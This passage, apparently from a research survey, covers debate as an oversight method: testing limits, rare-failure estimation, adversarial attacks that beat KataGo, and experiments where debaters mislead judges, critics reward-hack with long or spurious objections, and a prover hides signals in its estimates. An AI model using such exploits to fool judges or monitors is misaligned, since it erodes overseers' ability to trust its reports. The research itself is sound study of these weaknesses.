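The 2007 theorem gives different formulas for each algorithm. Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 hard-core set theorem concerns a single set of questions that is hard for many algorithms at once. Its measure of computing power is circuit size, the number of logic gates in a fixed network that computes the answer.

As Lu, Tsai and Wu (2011), in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs*, state it, the theorem starts from a yes-or-no function f that is mildly hard, so that every circuit of size s gets at least a fraction δ of inputs wrong. There must then be a set H, containing a fraction δ of all inputs, on which every circuit of size s′ errs at least (1 − γ)/2 of the time. Here γ can be any small positive number, and s′ is of the order of

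s / ((1/γ²) log(1/(γδ)))

With γ = 0.1, all these smaller circuits get at least 45% of H wrong, which is little better than tossing a coin.

This is much stronger than the fact that a model is always wrong on its own error set E. Every model has such a set, but another model may answer all the questions in it correctly. If a thousand models each get a different 0.1% of questions wrong, a majority vote among them is always right. In the hard-core set theorem, the same H is hard for every circuit of size s′, so switching to another circuit of that size doesn't avoid the problem.

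The circuits have to be smaller because the proof combines many of them. If every set of the required size had a small circuit that did well on it, a majority vote over enough of these circuits would get less than a fraction δ of all inputs wrong. The combined circuit would have size at most s, contradicting the assumption that f is hard for such circuits. For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the vote needs around a thousand circuits, up to a constant factor, so the conclusion applies only to circuits roughly a thousand times smaller than those in the assumption.

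An opponent who could draw every question uniformly from H would raise such a small circuit's error rate from perhaps 0.1% to at least 45%. Each question in H would become 1/δ times as likely, which corresponds to a density ratio of K = 1,000. But the opponent would not necessarily know which answers were wrong. If a small circuit could reliably identify the wrong answers, reversing them would give a combined circuit that did well on H. That would contradict the theorem if the combined circuit's size were at most s′.

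The theorem proves that H exists but does not provide an efficient way to find it or draw questions from it. A developer also cannot test the theorem's assumption by measuring one model's error rate, because the assumption concerns every circuit of a given size. Correlated errors between language models could come from a shared set of hard questions or from shared training data.

Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta prove a related result for SAT in *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*. If small circuits cannot solve SAT, there is a short list of satisfiable formulas such that every small circuit gets at least one of them wrong. An opponent with this list would not need to study the individual circuit, but would still have to find out which formula on the list that circuit gets wrong.

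### What clean tests can show

A developer who wants to rule out mistakes faces the same search as the opponent. Suppose the developer tests the honest debater on n random questions and finds no errors. If the error rate is ε, the chance of this result is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n ≈ ln(20)/ε ≈ 3/ε

After n clean tests, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at most about 3/n. Showing that ε is no more than 0.0001 takes 30,000 clean tests. One failure in those 30,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.00016.

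Larger debates require far more tests. The worked example required an error rate of one in 1.1 million against an opponent with full foresight, and establishing that rate would take about 3.3 million tests with no errors.

When an opponent chooses the questions, the bound after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3K/n, where K is the limit on the density ratio. In the last round of the worked example, K is 10,000, so even 30,000 clean tests give a bound of 100%. If the density ratio has no limit, clean tests give no bound.

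These figures also assume perfect grading. If another model grades the tests and misses 71% of wrong answers, the rate Jin and colleagues found for models judging their own answers, 30,000 clean tests limit ε only to about 0.00034. That limit assumes that the grader is equally likely to miss any mistake. If it always misses certain mistakes, no number of tests will reveal them. A grader can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own model tends to produce. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that developers must measure a grader on errors that the tested model actually makes.

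### Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

Researchers have tried to estimate failure rates well below 1/n without running more tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task and explains that ordinary sampling is inadequate because a sample with no failures looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into a series of more common ones. If six successive stages each have a one-in-ten chance, given that the previous stages occurred, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, but each stage is easy to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to the internal activations of transformers with one, two and four layers. It estimates the probability that a particular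 word fragment would be the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Earlier methods that search over input text often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The paper's method avoids many of these failures, but its accuracy depends on an approximate model of how the activations are distributed.

Importance sampling instead draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often, and reweights them. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce an output, that output counts as one-hundredth of an observation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of safety-trained models to make harmful replies more common. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event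 Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model but shifts computation during generation towards the partial outputs that look most informative.

Collecting realistic examples of a rare failure is harder than estimating its probability. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for collecting them on 21 tasks with a small language model, where the target behaviour had a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. The methods that used little compute, such as writing a special prompt, all produced examples that differed greatly from the model's natural failures. Fine-tuning on genuine examples worked better with enough compute, but each example first had to come from ordinary sampling, which takes 1/p attempts on average for a behaviour of probability p.

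In all these experiments, a program could recognise the target by looking for a certain word fragment or using a classifier trained to detect harmful replies. A developer estimating how often an honest debater is wrong has no such program for questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

Forecasting from one set of questions to a larger one is also difficult. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful reply, even when the model usually refused. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a logarithmic scale and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that later questions come from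 the same distribution as the test questions, and the misuse experiments covered only adversaries who do not adapt to the model's replies.

Small changes in wording can break this assumption. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If the same is true of wrong answers, a dishonest prover could keep a subclaim's meaning and search for the wording that the honest challenger is most likely to misjudge.

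## What experiments show about finding and removing rare mistakes

The clearest measurements of an opponent steering a strong player into its own mistakes come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is counted in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

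### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

The attacker could run a copy of KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It played many games against a frozen version of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan a move, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it from a random network and trained it against increasingly strong opponents, from early versions of KataGo without search to the latest version with 131,072 visits.

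The first successful attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After KataGo was given a hard-coded rule about when it may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

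The new attacker found that KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring. It sets up a small group of its own, lures KataGo into surrounding it, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won most games even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat any human:

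| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used only 600 visits.

The attacker plays badly against ordinary opponents. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice among the researchers beat it. This is good evidence that it wins by exploiting a particular weakness, since a generally stronger player would also beat novices.

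Extra search removed some of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten winning positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. These behave like fixed mistakes, presumably because the same network evaluates every position in the search and keeps misevaluating the ring.

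The experiments also show that the attacker benefits from modeling its opponent's search. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, five of them after reaching a winning position. It had been predicting KataGo's replies from the network alone, as if KataGo did not search. When the researchers let it simulate some of the search as well, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in some positions, but one needed 100,000.

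Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the attacker still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs, and it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, had much more success transferring the attack. After studying the attacker's games, he won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program available on the server. He understood the type of mistake, so he didn't need access to the program's network.

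KataGo had trained against itself for more than 15,000 GPU-days without correcting this weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. Copies of KataGo presumably shared it, so self-play offered little reward for trying to form a ring. An opponent with a different network, rewarded only for beating KataGo, finally found the weakness.

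### Training the mistakes away

Adversarial training trains a program on situations in which it loses. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the new versions. It began winning again, still by capturing rings of stones. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of a smaller set of games when KataGo used 100,000.

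Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They examined three:

1. KataGo's developers continued to train it on cyclic positions and raised their share to a few tenths of a percent of training games. The researchers attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024.
2. The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker.
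3. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly.

They trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with that of the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
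|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
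| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker A | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker B | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure reflects how briefly the researchers trained the transformer program, which still reached the level of top human players. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic one to its training in February 2024, but the researchers still found a cyclic attacker that beat the May network.

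The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, attacker A won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its training stalled. Attacker B also failed once KataGo searched more. The attacker from the ninth round kept winning at high visit counts, but it had used about five times as much training compute as attacker A.

During the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker won by varying the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. A human player barely notices these differences and can defend against every version in the same way, by capturing the inner group in time. Training corrected the mistakes KataGo had already made but did not teach it what they had in common. A developer who retested the program only on the old attacks would conclude that the problem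 was nearly solved.

The transformer's results are evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They also mention a hybrid of the two network designs that resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

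The repairs also made KataGo weaker. After the nine rounds, the original version beat the repaired one in 66% of games with 4,096 visits each. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them, so finding the mistakes took most of the compute. Tseng and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They suggest generating a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

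### How far the results carry over to debate

A Go attacker can steer toward far more states than the dishonest challenger in the worked example. Go has around 10^172 possible states, and the attacker may play any legal move on each turn. The challenger can reach only 10,000 end points, all written by the honest prover. The Go attacker's situation is closer to that of a dishonest prover.

But a Go player can survive many mistakes. The attacker has to capture a group large enough to decide the game and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to matter. In a debate with a strict consistency check, one wrong answer on the path is enough to lose. Go also has no equivalent of the rules, discussed in the next section, that let a debater withdraw an error.

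The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so each game gives the attacker a reliable signal about whether its strategy worked. In debate, the dishonest debater learns from the decisions of a judge, who may miss a real mistake or penalize a correct answer. The judge's errors make it harder for the dishonest debater to learn to exploit the honest debater's mistakes, but it can also win by exploiting the judge's errors.

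It also matters that KataGo was frozen while attackers searched for its weaknesses. During debate training, the honest debater keeps learning while its opponent searches, much as in the nine rounds of attack and defence. Once a developer deploys the honest debater without further training, it becomes a fixed target like KataGo. If both debaters are copies of one model, they have used the same amount of training compute. Several of the Go attackers used less than a tenth of their opponent's, so the Go results give no reason to expect that an opponent with fewer resources is harmless. The results don't measure how often a language model's mistakes form a pattern as easy to exploit as the ring.

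### Debates between people

Barnes and colleagues ran debates about short physics puzzles, with an honest expert defending the right answer and a dishonest one defending a clearly worse answer. Their target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In their early free-form debates, even capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right answer.

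Much of the trouble in these debates came from the dishonest debater drawing attention away from the flaws in its own argument. It ignored questions, claimed not to understand them or introduced new ones. It could also frame the problem misleadingly and then make claims that were each true, so the honest debater had to challenge the framing instead. The honest debater could lose this way without making a factual mistake.

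The team's choice of questions also kept honest mistakes rare. They looked for puzzles that debaters could answer reliably but judges could not, and preferred ones that their debaters understood deeply. They had trouble with a question about how slinkies behave because nobody could find a compelling explanation for what the videos clearly showed. Selecting questions this way was sensible for testing whether honesty has an advantage, but it left out cases where an honest expert is confident and wrong.

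In the later experiments by Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater made the weakly supported claim about icebergs described earlier. Judging was also difficult. Two trees of honest arguments already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the end points, the two sides often differed only slightly in how likely they said a claim was. The largest gap was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

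If a full tree has 60 claims and the honest debater gets each one wrong independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 45%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 6%. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue, so one who recognised a mistake could have steered the debate to it. But these experiments did not compare letting the dishonest debater choose with picking an objection at random.

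In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could consult information that the judge did not have. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge and has a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer. When more skilled human debaters replaced AI debaters, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. We would expect debate to improve in this way if weak honest debaters had been losing cases they could have won. However, both sides became more skilled, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the honest debater making fewer mistakes from the effect of it getting better at exposing lies or explaining itself to the judge.

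### When the judge causes the loss

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used a language model to write 68 debates about detective mysteries whose culprits were known. The debates used rhetorical tactics such as length and anchoring, which ties a judge's estimate to an early suggestion. These tactics influenced human judges. An honest debater who never makes mistakes can still lose this way, and no rule for choosing branches would prevent it.

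Debate can still improve human judgement overall. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, with similar gains in both groups. Nearly 30% of verdicts were still wrong, and the accuracy figures don't show whether this was because the side defending the truth argued badly or because the judges kept a false belief despite a sound argument.

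*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate corrected far more human beliefs than it reversed, but had less consistent effects when weaker models were the judges, improving some and making others worse. Panels of copies of the same AI judge found incorrect positions at least as persuasive as correct ones, so an honest debater's record in front of such a panel would be a poor measure of how often it had made a mistake.

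### Debates between models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both sides of a debate about hard mathematics problems. One copy, the generator, writes a solution, and another, the critic, argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers kept the answer key out of the debate training so they could use it to measure how accurate the judge's verdicts were.

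In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critic won on almost all problems. It had learned to write long critiques because they swayed the judge. At the start of training, slightly under 67% of the generator's answers were correct. If its accuracy was still near that level, about two-thirds of its losses were on problems it had answered correctly, so honest mistakes in the final answer cannot explain those losses.

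Limiting the critic to 150 words prevented this takeover. The judge's verdicts then stayed about as closely related to correctness as they had been at the start, while the relationship steadily weakened when the generator trained without a critic. With debate, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the answer key. However, the word limit may leave an honest critic too little space to explain a real flaw clearly.

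These results don't show how often the generator lost because of its own slips. The measure of the judge's performance combines wrong answers it accepted with correct answers it rejected. A critic may also fairly attack a flawed step behind a correct answer, even though the generator should still win. The rules give the generator some protection by telling the judge to decide on the final answer, not the reasoning. Someone would have to check each criticised step to separate honest slips from false accusations.

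Wells and colleagues concurrently used a similar set-up on easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator in that study became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed partly because the model in that study had almost mastered the problems before training, so the researchers handicapped it by shortening its private reasoning.

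*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to counting honest losses. It tests debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles without training the models. A proposer gives an answer and argues for it, and a critic may agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. The share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed about the same.

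So adding a critic did not, overall, make proposers with correct answers lose more often. But the critic was not instructed to oppose correct answers, and it did not learn from previous debates which objections would win. Its mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles. In those cases, the critic was the honest side and missed a flaw. The study is therefore better evidence about honest critics than about an opponent who searches for a prover's rare mistakes.

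In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also checked less themselves when they had a critic. In one pairing, they verified the answer in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. These judges tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony. If such a judge reaches the wrong verdict, an honest debater may have made a correct argument that nobody checked.

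A chance to reply made almost no difference in these debates between untrained models. In the three pairings where debate helped, verdicts with and without later speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a model with an even weaker judge, adding a reply by the generator compensated for the judge's weakness. A reply may matter more once the critic has learned to mislead.

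### Measuring honesty separately from judge accuracy

High judge accuracy can hide a protocol's weakness if the debaters are usually honest and correct. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a judge who believes whatever a model chooses to argue. One model they tried chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would appear to perform well despite accepting every lie.

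They propose measuring how much better a model scores when it argues for the truth. If a judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference is

log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29

In a demonstration with 100 questions and one judge model, debate gave truthful models a larger advantage than the other methods. The researchers told each model which answer to defend, so a "truthful" model started with the right answer. It could still make a mistake in its argument, but its score would not separate the effect of that mistake from the effects of the opponent's persuasiveness and the judge's errors. A hundred questions are also too few to measure an error that occurs once in a thousand.

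### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies the opponent's freedom to choose the branch while holding the honest model fixed, so the effect of steering on an honest debater's losses has been calculated but not directly tested. Kenton and colleagues changed how much the critic could write, but the generator was learning at the same time, and the debate did not branch. Elasky and colleagues kept their models fixed but did not train the critic to steer. The Go researchers trained attackers against a fixed program but did not compare them with attackers that had fewer moves to choose from.

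Researchers could adapt the Go method to run that test. They could freeze an honest prover and give it tasks in which a program can check every subclaim. The same prover would face a challenger that picks branches at random, one that picks after seeing the prover's current answers, and one that has trained against a private copy of the prover. If the checking program also acts as the judge, persuasion cannot affect the verdict, so any difference in the prover's losses comes from the choice of branch.

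In the worked example, the prover's losses rise steeply with the challenger's foresight if errors are independent, but stay equally low against every challenger if all the errors fall within a few trees. Results between these extremes would show how strongly a real model's mistakes cluster and how much of the available foresight a trained opponent can acquire.

The researchers could then replace the checking program with a human or model judge and hide the program's results from the judge. If the prover lost without giving a wrong answer on the chosen path, the likely cause would be the judge or the opponent's persuasion. When a loss followed a wrong answer, the researchers would still need to check why the judge ruled against the prover, because the judge might have missed the mistake and decided for some other reason.

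## Asking again and withdrawing errors

An honest debater could answer each question several times and submit the most common answer, or withdraw a wrong answer once the opponent has exposed it. Asking again helps only if the next attempt is likely to give a different answer, which depends on whether the debater's mistakes are independent across attempts or fixed.

### What a majority vote can remove

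Suppose a debater slips on 10% of its attempts at a question, independently each time. It makes eleven attempts and submits the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least six attempts are wrong. The chance of this is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003

where k runs from 6 to 11. The vote has cut a 10% error to about 0.03%. On a question that the debater gets wrong 90% of the time, the same sum gives the chance that the majority is right, so the vote makes the wrong answer 99.97% certain. Near the middle, voting does little either way. If the debater is wrong on 40% of attempts, the majority of eleven is still wrong 25% of the time.

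An opponent who can choose the questions will choose the ones that voting doesn't fix. In the worked example, the tree has 11,110 subclaims and the prover's error rate is 0.001. Suppose nine-tenths of the errors are slips and one-tenth are fixed mistakes. If the prover takes the majority of three attempts at every subclaim, nearly all the slips disappear and its error rate falls to about 0.0001. A challenger who picks branches at random then wins 0.04% of debates instead of 0.4%. But a challenger who knows all the fixed mistakes still wins 67% of debates, compared with 68% without the vote, because 67% of trees contain a fixed mistake. A developer who measured only the error rate would think the vote had made the prover ten times safer.

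Repeating a question can't alone reveal the mistakes a debater makes every time, because it gives those wrong answers as consistently as its correct ones. A developer with an answer key can measure how often the debater repeats a wrong answer. The models Jin and colleagues tested usually repeated theirs, so voting across repeated answers would probably have removed only a minority of their errors.

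### Protecting every step of a computation

If mistakes are independent, repetition can protect a debater even from an opponent who chooses where to attack. One version of doubly-efficient debate relies on this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a task as a computation of T steps, each of which writes a single bit. Some steps call for human judgement, and because people disagree, the answer to such a question is a probability, such as the chance that a randomly chosen rater would answer "yes". The prover claims that the computation would output 1 with a probability of at least two-thirds. If the claim is false, the probability is less than one-third.

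The debate goes through the computation in order:

1. The prover estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that this step uses. An honest prover simulates the step many times and reports the average.
2. A separate copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than the prover's estimate, the next bit is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.
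3. The challenger may stop the debate and dispute the estimate. If it does not, the debate moves to the next step.
4. If the challenger stops, the judge collects fresh samples for that step alone, from real people if the step calls for human judgement. The prover loses if the share of 1s differs from its estimate by at least a fixed tolerance, and wins otherwise.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the prover wins if the last bit is 1.

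In an example from the paper, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. The challenger disputes this estimate. The judge asks human raters, and the prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The joint draw in step 2 prevents a dishonest challenger from steering the computation into an unusual state where the prover's estimates are poor. If at least one of the two numbers is truly random and independent of the other, so is the fractional part of their sum. The debate therefore passes through each state about as often as the computation itself would, which keeps K, the bound on the density ratio, close to 1 for these states. However, the challenger can still stop at any step, so the prover needs a good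 estimate at every step.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples this takes. The chance that the average of n independent samples misses the true probability by s or more is at most

2 exp(−2ns²)

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the T estimates misses is no more than the sum of the T separate chances. To keep this total below f, the prover needs

n ≥ ln(2T/f) / (2s²)

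For an accuracy of 0.05 and a total failure probability of 1%, this is about 2,440 samples per step when T = 1,000 and 3,820 when T = 1,000,000. Each tenfold increase in the length of the computation adds about 460 samples per step. With this many samples, every estimate is accurate enough in at least 99% of debates, so even a challenger who could recognise every bad estimate would find none to attack.

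The prover in the earlier example, which had a 0.001 chance of a serious error at each of 10,000 steps, lost almost every debate. It can reduce its losses from sampling error to at most 1% of debates by taking slightly less than twice as many samples at each step. According to Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,520 samples are enough for a 0.001 chance of error at one step, and about 2,900 are enough to keep the chance of an error anywhere in the 10,000 steps below 1%.

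### How small errors add up

Even if every estimate is close to the truth, small errors could add up over a long computation and change its output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition. The computation satisfies the condition with constant L if changing the probability of every answer by at most some small amount changes the probability of its final output by less than L times that amount.

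A computation that picks one question at random and returns the answer has an L of about 1. At the other extreme, suppose a computation outputs 1 only if people approve all of its 1,000 steps, and they are certain to approve each one. Lowering each probability of approval by 0.001 reduces the probability that the computation outputs 1 from 100% to 37%, and L is about 1,000. For any computation, L is at most proportional to the number of steps.

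The protocol sets the judge's tolerance at about 1/(600L). An honest prover takes enough samples to bring its estimates within half of this tolerance, which leaves the other half for the judge's sampling error. The proof treats the prover's estimates as the true probabilities of a slightly different population of raters. Because this population is close to the real one, the condition limits the change in the final probability to less than 1/150.

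With these settings, an honest prover of a true claim wins at least 60% of the time against any challenger, and a dishonest prover of a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest challenger. A developer can widen the gap by repeating the whole debate and taking the majority verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 230 independent debates are enough to make the majority right 99% of the time.

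The judge's work grows with L², not with the length of the computation, so the protocol saves the judge work only if L grows more slowly than the square root of T. The constants in the proof are also very large. When L is 1, they require about 20 million samples at the disputed step. With 1,000 steps, an honest prover needs about 50 million simulated samples for each step. A version of the theorem with different constants has also been checked by computer. The theorem shows how the work grows, but its figures are not practical estimates of how many samples to use.

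### When every sample is wrong in the same way

More samples help only if they come from the right distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can simulate human judgement accurately without asking anyone. Suppose the prover believes that 30% of raters would see a flaw in a study when 80% actually would. Extra samples from its own simulation only bring its estimate closer to 30%. A challenger who knows about this mistake stops the debate there, the judge asks real people, and the prover loses. If the prover faces the same question in most repetitions of the debate, taking the majority verdict makes the loss almost certain.

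The same mistake could do damage after training, when, under the proposal, the developer stops consulting people and trusts the prover's output unless the challenger objects. A challenger that has learned at which steps the prover misjudges people could block a correct answer by objecting at one of them.

Small fixed mistakes are less serious. Holland and colleagues study a prover that deliberately shifts all its estimates in one direction to send hidden information. They show that a shift of less than a quarter of the judge's tolerance barely changes the prover's chance of winning against an honest challenger. A similarly small accidental miscalibration should have just as little effect on an honest prover's chance of winning.

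Their remedy for hidden signals would take some of this leniency away. It lets the challenger object to a persistent one-sided error over a window of rounds, and the smallest error it can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length. With a window of 400 rounds, a prover with a steady bias of one-fifth of the tolerance wins at most one debate in 150, even if its claim is true. The rule doesn't distinguish deliberate bias from accidental bias, so it would penalize an honest prover with the same miscalibration. A developer would have to correct the prover's calibration before using the rule.

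Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an approximately correct model of human judgement would be enough for the debaters. They also asked what debate can verify if the judge's own source of answers is wrong on some questions. In one version, the errors can fall on any set of questions, as long as the set is limited in size. In another, the questions are chosen at random, but the answers to them can be wrong in any way.

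These cases would also differ for a debater's mistakes. If nothing restricts where errors fall, they could all land in one debate, as in Irving's model of overwritten answers. If they occur at random, that is very unlikely, but a large tree will still contain a few errors.

### Searching when some answers are wrong

Asking every question again takes a lot of work when most answers are right the first time. In a search with unreliable answers, it can take less work to continue and go back after a mistake. Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal analysed a method of this kind in the early 1990s.

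Suppose we are looking for one item in a sorted list of 1,024. Comparing it with the middle of the list halves the range, so ten correct comparisons find it. If each comparison is right with probability 0.9, all ten are right only 35% of the time. The improved method begins each move by checking whether the item lies in the current range. If not, the search returns to the previous, larger range. Otherwise, it compares the item with the middle of the range and moves to the half the comparison indicates. After the range has shrunk to one item, each further check that confirms it increases the number of later errors needed to move the search away from it.

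One extra move can now reverse a wrong move, so it no longer ruins the search. If each move, including its check, goes in the right direction with probability 0.9, the search ends at the right item 98.9% of the time after 20 moves and more than 99.99% of the time after 30.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake that recurs every time can defeat the method. Suppose the comparison between the item and the middle of the list always gives the wrong result. The search moves to the wrong half, which has the middle of the list as one edge. Checking that half repeats the same comparison and gives the same wrong result, so the search never turns back.

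Debate has an advantage here because examining a subclaim can produce new evidence. In the code example, the prover would presumably have repeated its claim about the date library if asked again. Only the judge's check of the version number exposed the mistake. If the rules had let the prover go back a stage, it could have looked for another reason the change was safe.

In the Rényi–Ulam game, the person giving the answers may choose where to put the errors, but their number is limited. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because 2^20 is just over a million. Now suppose the first player may lie once. For each number, there are m + 1 possible patterns of answers to m questions, one with no lie and m with a lie in one place. Two different numbers must never produce the same pattern,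 so

1,000,000 × (m + 1) ≤ 2^m

The smallest m that satisfies this is 25, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough. Two lies require at least 29 questions, by a similar count. Each lie adds four or five questions, wherever the liar puts it.

A fixed mistake on one question counts as a single lie if the questioner asks that question only once and relies on other questions to expose it. Asking it again could use up the allowed number of lies without producing new information. A limit on the number of mistakes can therefore replace the assumption that they are independent, but the limit must hold for each search, which an honest debater's average error rate does not guarantee.

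### Letting a debater take back an answer

Suppose the prover in the worked example may withdraw a limited number of wrong answers. When the challenger exposes one, the prover corrects it, and the challenger picks again from the answers in that round but can't return to earlier rounds. If the challenger exposes another mistake after the prover has used all its withdrawals, the prover loses. The error rate is 0.001 as before, and all the mistakes are fixed.

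| Withdrawals allowed | Losses to a challenger who recognises errors in the current round | Losses to a challenger with full foresight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | over 99.99% |
| One | 0.08% | 19.7% |
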